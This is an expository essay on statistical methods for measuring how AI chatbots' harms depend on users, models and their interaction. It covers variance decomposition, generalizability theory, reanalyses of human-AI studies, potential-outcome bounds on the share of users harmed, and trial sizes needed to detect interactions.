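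Northcott gives an invented example with three strains of corn and three fertilisers. Changing the strain but not the fertiliser changes a plant's height by at most 10 cm, while changing the fertiliser but not the strain changes it by up to 60 cm. Analysis of variance assigns about 97% of the variation to fertiliser, which makes fertiliser look like a much more important cause than strain.

Lewontin was objecting to the argument that, because estimates of the heritability of IQ were high, spending on education could do little to raise IQ. A trait can have a heritability of 100% and still change completely when the environment does. Phenylketonuria, for example, is an inherited disorder that can cause severe intellectual disability, but a suitable diet prevents the disability.

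Heritability is a poor guide because it depends on which genes and environments are common. Rothman and Greenland illustrate this with yellow shanks, a trait that fowl develop only if they have certain genes and eat yellow corn. A farmer who feeds yellow corn to several strains sees the trait in only one and concludes that it is genetic. Another farmer keeps only that strain, feeds some birds yellow corn and others white, and concludes that the trait comes from diet.

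Studies of AI can repeat either farmer's mistake. Liu and colleagues planted the same errors for everyone, so differences in the errors could not explain any of the variation in their results. If a developer instead tests ten models with one scripted user, differences between users cannot explain any of the variation.

With the invented model A, trusting users suffer 12 harms per 100 conversations and sceptical users suffer 2. With model B, the rates are 4 and 6. Suppose that the two groups are equally large and that each model has half of each. The models' average rates are 7 and 5, each 1 away from the overall average of 6, so the model's variance is 1² = 1. The user groups' averages are 8 and 4, each 2 away, so the user's variance is 2² = 4. The interaction raises or lowers each rate by 3, so its variance is 3² = 9. The total is 14, of which the model accounts for 7%, the user for 29%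 and the interaction for 64%. Other mixes of users give very different shares.

| Share of users who are trusting | Model | User | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | 22% | 49% |
| One third | 0% | 31% | 69% |
| 50% | 7% | 29% | 64% |
| 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Only the proportion of trusting users differs between the rows (the first row sums to 101% because of rounding). When one third of users are trusting, the two models have the same average and the model's share is zero. But the choice of model still changes the number of harms per 100 conversations by 8 for trusting users and by 4 for sceptical ones. Lewontin calls analysis of variance a *local* analysis because its results describe one population at one time.

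The shares also cover only the variation among the four rates. If the four groups are the same size, this accounts for about 2.5% of the variation in whether a conversation ends in harm. The rest is variation among conversations in the same cell of the table.

Lewontin shows that removing a source of variation can increase the total variance. A variance share is therefore not the amount of variation that would disappear if everyone had the same genes or the same environment, though people sometimes read it that way. With equal groups of users, the total variance is 14. If everyone switched to model A, the choice of model would contribute no variation, but the rates would be 12 and 2 and the variance would rise to 25. If everyone switched to model B, the variance would fall to 1.

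Variance measures how much outcomes differ, not how bad they are. *Can ANOVA Measure Causal Strength?* (Northcott, 2008) makes this point about plants. Suppose both models acquired a flaw that added 20 harms per 100 conversations for every user. The average would rise from 6 to 26, but every variance share would stay the same. This is probably the most serious limitation for judging safety, because flaws common to all models would add nothing to the model's share of the variance.

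### The norm of reaction

Lewontin wanted geneticists to study the *norm of reaction* instead, a table or graph of the outcome for each genotype in each environment. He plotted one from an experiment on fruit flies, showing how many larvae with different chromosomes survived at three temperatures. A few chromosomes led to poor survival at every temperature, but many of the other lines on the graph crossed, so the chromosome with the best survival at one temperature often had worse survival than others at another.

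The four harm rates for models A and B are a small norm of reaction, with kinds of user in place of temperatures. They stay the same when the mix of users changes, and anyone who knows the mix can use them to calculate the average harm and the variance shares. But the four rates can't be worked out from the average and the variance shares. If model A led to 0 harms with trusting users and 10 with sceptical users, while model B led to 8 and 6, the variance shares would be the same as before, but model A would be safer for trusting users and model B for sceptical ones.

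Lewontin allows an exception when the effects of genes and environment simply add up. The difference between two genotypes is then the same in every environment, and analysis of variance does reveal how the causes work. But he objects to assuming that the effects add up just because the assumption is simple or because one study found little interaction. A study that covers a narrow range of environments will usually underestimate the interaction over the whole range. For the same reason, a trial in which crowd workers respond similarly to two models doesn't show that children or people in a crisis would too.

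Human geneticists can't measure norms of reaction for complex traits, because they can't raise the same genotype in many environments. AI developers are better placed, since they can give exact copies of a model to thousands of users. But users can't be copied, and someone who has just been misled by one model may be warier of the next. Estimating how much variance is due to users and how much to models therefore takes carefully designed studies.

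Northcott points out that a norm of reaction holds only under fixed background conditions, such as a given level of oxygen or soil acidity. In the experiment by Jones and colleagues, the AI assistant was more than twice as persuasive when people did not learn the right answer after each conversation, so a table of harm rates measured in one condition would be badly wrong for the other.

### Compared with what?

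Northcott's alternative to analysis of variance is to measure a cause by comparing what happened with what would have happened under a stated alternative:

strength of cause = E(C₁ & W) − E(C₀ & W)

Here E is the size of the effect, C₁ is the actual cause, C₀ is the alternative, and W is the background conditions, which stay the same. In his corn example, the tallest plants combine the most expensive strain with the best fertiliser and reach 145 cm. The best fertiliser adds 45 cm compared with the average of the other two fertilisers, and the most expensive strain adds 7.5 cm compared with the average of the other two strains. Genes add the full 145 cm compared with having no genes, and the environment also adds the full 145 cm compared with one in which nothing could grow.

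Northcott therefore thinks that Sober found one kind of causal importance, measured against two different alternatives. Holmes's shot made all the difference to Moriarty compared with nobody shooting, and none compared with Watson shooting. This unifies the two answers, but to count Holmes's shot as important, we must suppose that Watson would have held his fire, when in the story he would have fired. Northcott acknowledges that many philosophers would not read "if Holmes had not shot" in this way.

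An advantage of his measure for models and users is that it gives an answer in numbers of harms. Trusting users of model A suffer 12 harms per 100 conversations. Using model A instead of model B accounts for 8 of these, and being trusting instead of sceptical accounts for 10. Sceptical users of model B suffer 6 harms per 100 conversations. Using model B instead of model A accounts for 4 of these, and being sceptical instead of trusting accounts for 2. As with attributable fractions, these numbers can overlap.

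The measure also requires an alternative to compare the model with, and a claim that a model caused a certain amount of harm is incomplete without one. A chatbot's medical advice may look harmful compared with a doctor's and helpful compared with a web search. The answer may be different again for a person who has no other source of advice.

Decisions also depend on the available alternatives. In Northcott's example, a farmer can afford to change either her mix of fertilisers or her mix of strains. Depending on which new mixes are for sale, new fertilisers might add 7.5 cm to the average height and new strains 2.5 cm, or the fertilisers might add 3 cm and the strains 5 cm. The variance shares of her present crop are the same either way, so she can't use them to decide which to buy.

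The same goes for a regulator who has equal numbers of trusting and sceptical users, half of them on each model. Moving everyone to model B would prevent 1 harm per 100 conversations. Training every trusting user to behave like a sceptical one would prevent 2, consistent with users' larger share of the variance. But if the training worked on only a third of trusting users, it would prevent about 0.7, and moving everyone to model B would prevent more. Giving each group the model that is safer for it would prevent 3, more than either intervention, without changing any model or user.

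### In defence of variance shares

The philosopher Neven Sesardic thinks Lewontin's criticism goes too far. In *Heritability and Genetic Causation*, Oftedal (2005) sets out his replies, the first being that a local analysis can still be causal. Oftedal largely agrees. She compares genetic differences to pressing a key that moves a cursor. The hardware and software also cause the movement, but we normally take them as given and ask what triggered it. Similarly, if everyone uses the same model, differences between users can cause some people to be harmed and others not. But that finding doesn't show how many of these users a different model would have harmed.

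Sesardic also argues that heritability should be similar in similar populations, even when effects are not additive. The invented example supports this. If the share of trusting users falls from 50% to 45%, the model's share of the variance falls from 7% to 4%, the user's rises from 29% to 30%, and the interaction's rises from 64% to 67%. Oftedal objects that it is very hard to tell whether two environments are similar in the ways that matter. In the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues, for example, people followed more of the wrong advice merely because the display included separate verdicts that agreed, though few people would have called that a different environment.

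The evidence on whether interactions are rare is weaker on both sides. Lewontin relies on evidence from plants and flies. Sesardic cites researchers who say that interactions are hard to find in human behaviour, but Oftedal notes that several of them said this to explain why they ignored interactions, and that experiments on complex human traits are extremely difficult to run. She regards the question as open. Neither side's evidence is much help in judging whether interactions between users and models are rare, but researchers can test this directly.

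Another dispute concerns causes that work indirectly. Lewontin imagines that a gene affects skin colour, that employers discriminate by skin colour, and that the people they reject earn less. Analysis of variance would count the difference in income as genetic. Sesardic (2003), in *Heritability and indirect causation*, replies that critics who use such cases against heritability misunderstand the methods of behaviour genetics. In a sense, the statistic is right, because the gene does make a difference to income in this example, but employers could still remove that difference by ending the discrimination. Similarly, if every model gave worse advice to people who made spelling mistakes, the extra harm would appear in the user's share of the variance, even though developers could remove it by changing the models.

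## Measuring the interaction between person and system

A study with the right design can measure how strongly users and models interact. Psychologists have worked on such designs since the 1950s, first for pupils and teaching methods, then for people and situations, and then for pairs of people.

### Pupils, situations and partners

In 1957 the psychologist Lee Cronbach complained that his field had split in two. Experimenters compared treatments and regarded differences between people as a nuisance, while other psychologists measured those differences and ignored treatments. He wanted both groups to look for *aptitude-by-treatment interactions*, in which the best treatment depends on the person. An aptitude is any characteristic that affects how someone responds to a treatment. If anxious pupils learn more from structured lessons and confident pupils learn more from open discussion, a school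 that adopts the method with the better average result will teach some pupils with the method that suits them less.

By 1975 Cronbach was much less hopeful. Interactions found in one study often failed to appear in the next, and he suspected they depended on further factors, which themselves depended on others. He compared this to a hall of mirrors. He also warned that findings about people go out of date as society changes. Findings about users and models could go out of date much faster, since developers replace models within months.

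Personality psychologists had a similar argument after 1968, when Walter Mischel pointed out that measures of personality rarely correlated above about 0.3 with what people did in any one situation. Some concluded that situations matter and personality doesn't. Later work found that people's average behaviour over many days is fairly stable, and so are some of their reactions to particular situations. One child may regularly become aggressive when other children tease him, and another when adults scold him. The same data can therefore show both a stable average for each person and a stable interaction between person and situation.

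The *social relations model*, which David Kenny and colleagues developed in the 1980s, applies this idea to pairs of people. It treats Ann's liking for Bob as the sum of how much Ann likes people in general (the *actor* effect), how much people in general like Bob (the *partner* effect), and how much Ann likes Bob in particular (the *relationship* effect). Separating these effects requires Ann to rate several people and several people to rate Bob. If the user is the actor and the model is the partner, the relationship effect is the user-by-model interaction.

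### Four parts of a score

Cronbach also led the development of *generalizability theory*, which statisticians use when a test score depends on the examiner, the task and the day as well as on the person taking the test. For models that we score by how well their users do, the simplest version is:

score = mean + model + user + model-by-user + error

The model and user terms are the main effects. The model-by-user term is the interaction, which is specific to the pair and would recur if the same user used the same model again. Error is everything that would not recur, including luck, tiredness and randomness in the model's output. Each term has a *variance component*, the amount of variation in scores that comes from it.

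How many of these components a study can estimate depends on who tries what.

| Design | What the study can separate |
|---|---|
| Each user tries one model once | Model averages only; user, interaction and error are mixed together |
| Each user tries one model several times | Model averages and error; user and interaction are mixed together |
| Every user tries every model once | Model and user; interaction and error are mixed together |
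| Every user tries every model several times | All four |

Repetition matters because chance differences between single sessions can look like an interaction. Suppose Ann catches eight mistakes with model A and four with model B, while Ben catches four with A and eight with B. One lucky and one unlucky session for each of them could produce this crossover. If the pattern returns when they try both models again with new mistakes to catch, luck becomes a much less plausible explanation. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) has the same limitation in a more complicated design, with only one observation for each combination of conditions, so its highest-order interaction can't be separated from error.

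A survey that people answered twice illustrates how much repetition can reveal. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) analyses 76,146 pairs of repeated answers, after removing the differences between questions' average answers. Only 6% of the remaining variance came from people's general tendency to give high or low answers. Another 55% came from stable differences in how particular people answered particular questions, and 38% was transient. With only one answer per question, a researcher could not have separated the last two and might have dismissed both as noise. The proportions may be quite different for users and models.

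### How many users a ranking needs

A large interaction does not prevent researchers from ranking models reliably by their average scores. Suppose the variance between models is 1 and the interaction and error together have a variance of 9. If the same *n* users each try every model once, the reliability of the ranking is:

reliability = 1 / (1 + 9/*n*)

Reliability here is the share of the variance in the models' observed averages that comes from real differences between the models. It is 0.1 with one user, 0.5 with 9, 0.8 with 36, and 0.9 with 81. The user term drops out because every user tries every model, so a careless user lowers all the averages equally.

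If each user tries only one model, differences between users no longer cancel out. With a user variance of 4, the error variance per user rises from 9 to 13, and a reliability of 0.8 requires 52 users for each model. Comparing ten models would then require 520 people instead of 36, although each of the 36 would have to attend ten sessions.

How well the ranking applies to an individual depends on how much of the 9 is interaction and how much is error, which the ranking's reliability doesn't show. Assuming normally distributed effects, the last column below gives the chance that, of two models picked at random, the one with the better true average is also better for a given user.

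| Interaction and error (invented figures) | Reliability with 36 users, one session per model | Reliability with 36 users, ten sessions per model | Chance that the better model on average is better for a given user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction 0, error 9 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 100% |
| Interaction 1, error 8 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 75% |
| Interaction 8, error 1 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 61% |

In the bottom row, a regulator could rank the models confidently and still give four in ten users the wrong advice about which of two models to use. Extra sessions with the same users barely improve the ranking, because the uncertainty comes mainly from which users happened to be in the study.

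*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) demonstrates the same problem with simulated data. Three language models graded 120 requests written by learners of English, five times under each of four wordings of the instructions. A single model with a single wording was highly consistent with itself, at about 0.93, but its reliability as a guide to the grades that other acceptable models and wordings would give was only 0.74. Running it five times raised this reliability to 0.78, while running each of the three models once raised it to 0.87. A developer who tests repeatedly with one group of similar users is like a researcher who keeps rerunning one grader.

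Models can differ clearly in their ratings even when users agree poorly with one another. In *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (2026), people rated four models' answers to questions about abuse carried out through technology. Their agreement coefficient was below 0.4, but the models' average ratings still differed significantly. Such comparisons can require many raters, however. *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026) ranks systems that read Indian languages aloud. It took about 200 raters for five systems, and about 100 for seven, before the order closely matched that of the full evaluation. Even then, the scores were less certain than the order.

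Checking whether models meet a safety threshold is harder than ranking them, because a sample of unusually careful users could bring every model below the maximum harm rate without changing the ranking. User variance therefore counts as error when checking a threshold. With a user variance of 4, a sample of 36 users, which gave a reliability of 0.80 for ranking, gives only 0.73 for the absolute level.

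All these figures assume that the users are a random sample from the population of interest. The ranking of the invented models A and B depends on the share of trusting users, so even a large sample can reliably give the wrong ranking for a population with a different share. Researchers can also treat the people in a study as the only ones who matter, which raises the coefficient because the interaction stops counting as error. In Kishore's example, treating the three graders this way raises the coefficient from 0.93 to 0.98 when all four wordings are used. The higher figure is valid only for claims about those three graders.

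Reliability also doesn't guarantee that the score measures safety. Kishore built a preference for longer answers into all the simulated graders, and the checks of reliability and of agreement with human graders did not detect it. People rating models can have such a bias too. In the study of technology-facilitated abuse, participants' ratings did not differ significantly between answers that experts considered perfect and those they considered flawed. If all users find the same fluent mistake convincing, a larger sample will only make the wrong ranking more stable.

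### Separating two abilities

*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) applies these ideas to people answering questions with a chatbot. It reanalyses the ChatBench dataset, in which 667 people gave 11,008 answers to 396 multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Participants first answered questions alone and then answered nine others with either GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker model. Each person was randomly assigned one model and kept it throughout.

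The analysis uses *item response theory*, which estimates people's abilities and questions' difficulties together:

log-odds of a right answer = ability − difficulty

Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of a right answer is 50%, and when ability is one unit higher, it is 73%. Because the estimate of ability accounts for difficulty, people don't look less able just because they got harder questions. Riedl and Weidmann gave each person two abilities, one for working alone and one for working with AI. They also let each question's difficulty change when AI was available.

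Treating people's ability when working alone and their ability with AI as two separate abilities predicted new answers clearly better than treating them as one. The correlation between the two was 0.34, so people who did best alone were only somewhat more likely to do best with AI. This figure is uncertain, partly because most participants answered just three questions alone. Among those who answered six, the correlation was 0.64. Even then, at least 38% of the variation in ability with AI could not be predicted from how well people did alone.

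Working with GPT-4o raised accuracy by an estimated 24 percentage points, and working with Llama raised it by an estimated 16. The variance in ability was 59% smaller with AI than without it, mainly because weaker participants gained more. Some of this difference in gains is a ceiling effect, since a person who already answers most questions correctly has little room to improve.

People whose prompts showed more awareness of what the AI might know or need to know also performed better when working with it. This awareness did not clearly predict how well they performed alone. Another AI model scored the prompts, and Riedl and Weidmann acknowledge that a good prompt may get a better answer whether or not its writer was thinking about what the AI knows. But if the association is causal, users contribute part of the answer quality that appears to come from the model.

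The most relevant estimates for harm are of how often people got a question wrong with AI that they would have answered correctly alone. This happened on an estimated 8.6% of questions with GPT-4o and 12.3% with Llama. Most of the difference arose because Llama was wrong more often (on 58% of questions, compared with 31% for GPT-4o). When the model was wrong, the rate was 10.0% with GPT-4o and 12.9% with Llama.

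These numbers give some support to the simple formula that multiplies a model's error rate by the share of errors its users follow. People using the more accurate model did not seem to be more easily misled by each error. However, about two thirds of the harmful switches with GPT-4o were on questions the model gets right, so counting the model's errors would miss them. The estimates also come from simulating a formula in which the effects of user and model add on the log-odds scale. The simulation therefore could not have revealed whether some people were especially easy for GPT-4o to mislead.

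### The interaction they could test

Riedl and Weidmann tested whether some people gained more from AI on hard questions and others on easy ones. Adding this user-by-difficulty interaction did not improve predictions. In simulations, the test had at least an 80% chance of detecting an interaction whose variance was 16% of the variance in people's overall gains from AI. A large interaction is therefore unlikely, but a small one remains possible.

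The evidence about particular questions is weaker. Nobody answered the same question repeatedly under the same conditions, so the data cannot separate being unusually suited to a question from being lucky. Riedl and Weidmann acknowledge this, yet they conclude that the benefit of working with AI is "free of idiosyncratic user × item dynamics", which is a stronger claim than the design supports.

They did find one small interaction. People who were especially good at working with AI, given their solo ability, had a larger advantage on questions the AI tended to get right. There is modest evidence that accounting for this interaction improves predictions, which suggests that the effects are nearly, but not exactly, additive.

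None of these results measures the interaction between users and models, because no participant used both models. If Ann does well with GPT-4o, she may be good at using chatbots generally or she may suit GPT-4o in particular, and we cannot tell which from her nine answers with it. Riedl and Weidmann give a version of their formula for future studies that includes a term for compatibility between user and model, but they note that this term is "not identified here".

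They could, however, check for an aptitude-by-treatment interaction of the kind Cronbach had in mind, because everyone had answered questions alone before getting a model. They found no sign that GPT-4o's advantage over Llama depended on solo ability. The estimated difference was 0.02 on the log-odds scale (95% interval −0.12 to 0.17). This is useful evidence against one plausible interaction, but users may differ in many other ways that affect which model suits them, such as how readily they defer to a confident answer.

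### When the AI gives advice once

Deference is easier to study when everyone gets the same advice. Riedl and Weidmann also reanalysed an experiment that Gagan Bansal and colleagues published in 2021, with 1,621 people and 65,840 answers. Participants judged whether book or beer reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. Some worked alone, while others saw an AI's answer, its confidence and in some cases an explanation, but could not ask it anything.

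On average, people with the AI were more accurate than people alone or the AI alone, but this depended entirely on whether the AI was right.

| Change in accuracy compared with working alone (percentage points) | Book reviews | Beer reviews | Logic questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the AI was right | +6.3 | +11.3 | +24.7 |
| When the AI was wrong | −10.9 | −13.2 | −14.2 |

On all 23 questions the AI got wrong across the three tasks, people with the AI did worse than people without it. The sample of questions matters as much as the sample of users. When Riedl and Weidmann treated the 20 logic questions as a sample from all similar questions, they could no longer be confident that people with AI would beat both people alone and AI alone. The estimated advantage was 4.2 points, with an interval from −2.1 to 9.9.

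In the conversations with GPT-4o and Llama, by contrast, people improved even on questions that the model "could not solve" alone. Riedl and Weidmann regard this as evidence that the exchange itself produced something new. But they counted a question as solved only if the model got it right more than half the time, so the model may often have supplied the right answer to some of these questions.

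People in the one-way experiment differed considerably in how much they deferred to the AI. On two of the three tasks, deference varied almost as much between people as accuracy did. This implies an interaction between users and AI systems even though everyone used the same system. Suppose a deferential person is right 95% of the time when the AI is right and 30% when it is wrong, while a more independent person is right 80% and 60% of the time. The deferential person does better with an AI that is right 84% of the time (85% against 77%), but the independent person does better with one that is right half the time (70% against 63%).

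This interaction reverses the ranking of the users but not of the AI systems, because both users do better with the more accurate system. A study could therefore find that users vary greatly in how much a system's errors hurt them, but find no reason to recommend different systems to different users.

### Synergy without interaction

People disagree about whether outcomes belong to the pair partly because they use the word "synergy" in different ways. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, propose a definition based on information. They divide the information that the human and the AI together provide about an outcome into four parts. One part is available only from the human, one only from the AI, and one from either. The fourth, synergy, is available only from both together.

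A simple case shows why this differs from a statistical interaction. Suppose harm occurs only when the model makes an error and the user fails to catch it. Each happens half the time, independently of the other. Knowing both facts determines whether harm occurs and gives 0.81 bits of information, compared with one bit for the result of a fair coin toss. Knowing only one of them gives 0.31 bits. Riedl and Rosas often count the smaller of the two individual amounts as shared information. By this rule, 0.31 bits are shared, neither source provides unique information, and the remaining 0.50 bits are synergy.

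Well over half of the information is therefore synergistic. Yet the harm rate is the model's error rate multiplied by the user's failure rate, so there is no interaction when we measure harm in ratios. Other rules for counting shared information can give a different split, and Riedl and Rosas accept that no rule is best for every purpose. They also agree that the synergy in the ChatBench data could come from a process in which abilities add, and that we cannot identify an effect particular to the pair from data in which each person has only one AI partner.

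If "outcomes belong to the dyad" means only that both the user and the model must contribute, even a purely multiplicative process satisfies it. A stronger version says we can't predict how a pair will do from how the user does with other models and how the model does with other users. Riedl and Weidmann's results are some evidence against the stronger version, since general abilities and question difficulty accounted for much of what happened. But they tested that version directly only for solo ability, with two models and questions that had one right answer. Someone deciding whether to follow medical advice, by contrast, has no list of four options and may never learn which choice was right.

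### When the AI can do the whole task

How much users seem to matter also depends on how much of the work the model can do without them. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, consider job tests in which candidates may use an AI assistant. Someone without the relevant skill can paste the task into the assistant and submit its reply. The *AI floor* is the chance that the best such shortcut passes. If the floor is *c* and a candidate has the skill to do the human part of a task with probability *F*, then:

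chance of passing = *c* + (1 − *c*) × *F*

Suppose *F* is 20% for one candidate and 80% for another. With no floor, their pass rates differ by 60 percentage points. A floor of 50% raises the rates to 60% and 90%, a difference of only 30 points. For a task whose difficulty matches the candidate's ability, a floor of 50% cuts the information the task gives about that ability to a third, so a test needs three times as many tasks to be equally precise. If the assistant always succeeds alone, every candidate passes and the user appears not to matter.

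When studies of harm use tasks that are easy for the model, their finding that users hardly differ may not apply to the harder tasks on which the model makes mistakes.

The floor can also change even if the people stay the same. In one of Peh and colleagues' tests, the AI made a particular mistake nine times in ten, but only four times in ten after they added six facts to the task's materials. The added facts did not change the human part of the task. Their evidence comes from simulated candidates using one AI model, and they work for an institute that is developing such a test commercially. Experiments with real candidates could show whether people use the same shortcuts.

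Peh and colleagues also suggest a way to find out how much of the error comes from the model. A model can answer the same request differently each time, but a candidate normally sees only one answer. Researchers can replay the request many times without the candidate and measure how much the answers vary. Safety studies could also use this method to separate bad luck in the model's output from bad luck in how a person responded to it. They would still need repeated sessions, because a person who has already seen a problem cannot respond to it as if it were new.

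### A study in which everyone used every model

*Response drift across frontier large language models* (Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the design needed to measure user-by-model interaction. Each of 47 people put the same 62 questions to ten models and rated how faithfully each answer matched an expert's reference answer, without seeing which model had written it. Across the 29,140 ratings, differences between models accounted for 41% of the variance, differences between questions for 14% and differences between people for 9%. The remaining 36% was residual.

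The analysis has no term for the interaction between person and model, so any such interaction is part of the 36% residual, along with chance and other interactions. One of these, between models and questions, seems large. Claude had the best average rating on 29 questions and Gemini on 31, although their overall averages were close.

Aledhari and colleagues could estimate the missing interaction term from their existing data, because each person rated 62 answers from every model. If Ann rated one model unusually highly across many questions, compared with both her other ratings and other people's ratings of that model, luck would be an unlikely explanation. But the estimate would probably understate how much users matter in ordinary use. Participants pasted in the questions word for word, could not steer the conversation, and judged the answers without acting on them. They also had to agree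 with experts on at least 80% of practice ratings before starting, which removed some of the differences between them.

A study of harm would instead let people talk freely with each model about their own problems or realistic substitutes, and record what they decided to do. Each person would need at least two sessions with every model, in random order and with a new but comparable problem each time. With 36 people and five models, that makes at least 360 sessions.

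## Effects that differ from user to user

Even if Ann has several sessions with each of two models, she uses them on different days and for different problems, so nobody sees how the same conversation would have gone with the other model. For serious harms, even repeated sessions aren't possible. The man with bromism can't go back to the day he gave up chloride and consult something other than ChatGPT. To describe how a model's effect varies from person to person, statisticians start with the outcomes each person could have had, then work out what an experiment can reveal about those outcomes.

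### Potential outcomes

Suppose researchers randomly give a chatbot to half of a large group and score everyone's wellbeing a month later. Each person has two *potential outcomes*: Y(1), their score if they get the chatbot, and Y(0), their score if they don't. The *individual effect* is Y(1) − Y(0). Researchers can't observe it, because they see only one of the two scores for each person. The same notation works for comparing two models, with Y(1) as the outcome with model A and Y(0) with model B.

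The *average treatment effect* is the mean of all the individual effects. Random assignment makes the two halves alike on average, so the half without the chatbot scores roughly what the other half would have scored without it, and researchers can estimate the average effect from the difference between the halves' mean scores. The *conditional effect* is the mean of the individual effects among people who share a trait, such as living alone. Researchers can estimate it by comparing the people in each half who have that trait. A treatment has *heterogeneous effects* when the individual effects are not all equal.

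A chatbot can do a lot of harm even if its average effect is zero. Suppose it raises the scores of 90% of users by 1 point and lowers the scores of the other 10% by 9 points. The average effect is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9 = 0, and it would still be zero in a trial with a million participants.

Adding the same amount to everyone's score would not change the spread of the scores, so a different spread with the chatbot means that the effects differ. But the difference can be easy to miss. If scores have a standard deviation of 10 without the chatbot, and the effects are unrelated to what people would otherwise have scored, the standard deviation with the chatbot is about 10.4. Equal spreads also don't prove that effects are equal. If half of people would score 40 without the chatbot and half would score 60, a chatbot that raised the first half to 60 and lowered the second half to 40 would leave both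 the average and the spread unchanged.

Conditional effects can hide harm too. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 users live alone, and that 50 of these are among the 100 who lose 9 points. The conditional effect is −4 for users who live alone and about +0.4 for everyone else. Fifty of the 900 users who live with others still lose 9 points, but a developer might conclude from the positive effect that the chatbot is good for that group.

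### What share of users does it harm?

Many harms are yes-or-no events, such as ending up in hospital. Suppose 10 of every 100 people come to harm with the chatbot, and 10 of every 100 without it. Two very different populations could produce this result.

| Invented populations of 100 | Come to harm either way | Only with the chatbot | Only without it | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First population | 10 | 0 | 0 | 90 |
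| Second population | 0 | 10 | 10 | 80 |

The chatbot harms nobody in the first population, but in the second it harms ten people and protects ten others. A trial measures only the rate in each half, so the chatbot may have harmed anywhere from none to 10% of users. More participants would make the estimates of the two rates more precise but would not narrow this range.

According to *Sharp symbolic nonparametric bounds for measures of benefit* (2023), people commonly misunderstand this point. Without strong, untestable assumptions, even a randomised trial can't establish the probability that a treatment benefits someone. If we assumed, for example, that the chatbot never protects anyone, the share of users it harms would be the difference between the two rates, which is zero here. But a chatbot could easily harm some users with bad medical advice and protect others by persuading them to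 see a doctor.

If a share *p*₁ of people come to harm with the chatbot and a share *p*₀ without it, the share it harms must lie between two limits:

max(0, *p*₁ − *p*₀) ≤ share harmed ≤ min(*p*₁, 1 − *p*₀)

The lower limit holds because the chatbot must have caused at least the net increase in harm. The upper limit holds because the chatbot can't have harmed more people than came to harm while using it, or anyone who would have come to harm anyway. *Estimation of Treatment Harm Rate via Partitioning* (2025) credits these limits to Gadbury and colleagues (2004) and gives a version that uses what researchers know about each participant. *What's the Harm?* (2022) also gives limits that are as narrow as the data allow, and methods for estimating them from a sample.

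Knowing a trait can narrow the range considerably.

| Harms per 100 people (invented figures) | With the chatbot | Without it | Share the chatbot harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting users | 18 | 2 | 16% to 18% |
| Sceptical users | 2 | 18 | 0% to 2% |
| Everyone, if half are trusting | 10 | 10 | 8% to 10% |

Both overall rates are still 10%, but now the chatbot must have harmed at least 8% of users. The trait can be people's own choice of whether to use the chatbot. Suppose that half of people choose it on their own, and 18% of them come to harm. If a trial of similar people shows that 10% come to harm when everyone uses it, the rate among those who would otherwise avoid it must be 2%. The same reasoning, applied to people without the chatbot, can complete the table.

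*Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (2024) discusses an example that combines trial data with data on people's choices in this way, and distinguishes two senses of harm. *Interventionist* harm means that in some group with a known feature, more people would die with the treatment than without it. *Counterfactual* harm means that the treatment would kill some people who would otherwise live, whether or not anyone can identify them.

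A regulator choosing one model for everyone may need only the first sense, since 10 people in 100 are harmed in either of the invented populations whatever it decides. But the chatbot is to blame for harm in only one of the two populations. Someone who wants to attribute harm to a model therefore needs to know which case they are dealing with, and a trial may be unable to show that.

### Traits that predict an effect and traits that cause it

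If trusting users are more often ill than sceptical ones, that can explain both why they come to harm more often and why the choice of model matters more for them. Suppose a risky model causes 10 more harms per 1,000 users than a safe one among people who are ill, and 2 more among people who are healthy, regardless of how trusting they are. If 75% of trusting users are ill but only 25% of sceptical ones, the risky model causes 8 more harms per 1,000 trusting users and 4 more per 1,000 sceptical users.

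Trust is an *effect modifier* here, which means that the model's effect differs between people with and without the trait. To find effect modification, researchers need to randomise only the model. A *causal interaction* means that changing the trait would change the model's effect. If Y(*m*, *t*) is the outcome when an experimenter sets both the model *m* and the level of trust *t*, the interaction is the average of:

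[Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 1)] − [Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 0)]

In the example this is zero, because changing anyone's trust would not change the model's effect. Estimating it requires either an experiment that sets both factors or convincing evidence that people who differ in trust don't also differ in something else that matters.

Riedl and Weidmann randomised the model but not people's ability, so when they checked whether GPT-4o's advantage over Llama depended on how well people did alone, they were testing for effect modification. The same is true of Rahman and colleagues' finding that people who knew less about investing seemed easier to persuade. Even if that result holds up, it doesn't show that a course on investing would protect anyone.

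Effect modification is still enough to decide who should get which model. Giving the safe model to trusting users would prevent 8 harms per 1,000 of them, whether trust or illness explains the difference. But effect modification is misleading when someone takes it to mean that trusting users brought the harm on themselves.

Researchers can't randomly assign personality, but they can set some of the conditions that affect how people behave. For example, telling people the right answer after each conversation, as Jones and colleagues did, can make them less easily persuaded. An experiment that varied both the model and this feedback could find a causal interaction between them, but it wouldn't establish one between the model and a trusting personality.

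### Why interactions are hard to find

An interaction is a difference between two differences, so its estimate includes the random error of four group averages. Suppose a trial has *N* participants, half of whom get each model, and scores with a standard deviation of σ. The standard error of the average effect is 2σ/√*N*. If half of the participants have a trait, the standard error of the interaction between trait and model is twice as large, 4σ/√*N*. Detecting an interaction as large as the average effect therefore takes four times as many participants, and detecting one half as large takes sixteen times as many.

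| What the trial should detect | Participants for an 80% chance of detecting it |
|---|---|
| Average effect of 0.2 standard deviations | about 785 |
| Interaction of 0.2, if half of people have the trait | about 3,140 |
| Interaction of 0.2, if 10% have the trait | about 8,720 |
| Interaction of 0.1, if half have the trait | about 12,560 |

These figures are for wellbeing scores and similar scales, and detecting rare harms requires far larger trials. Small groups are expensive to study, even though they are often the ones people worry about.

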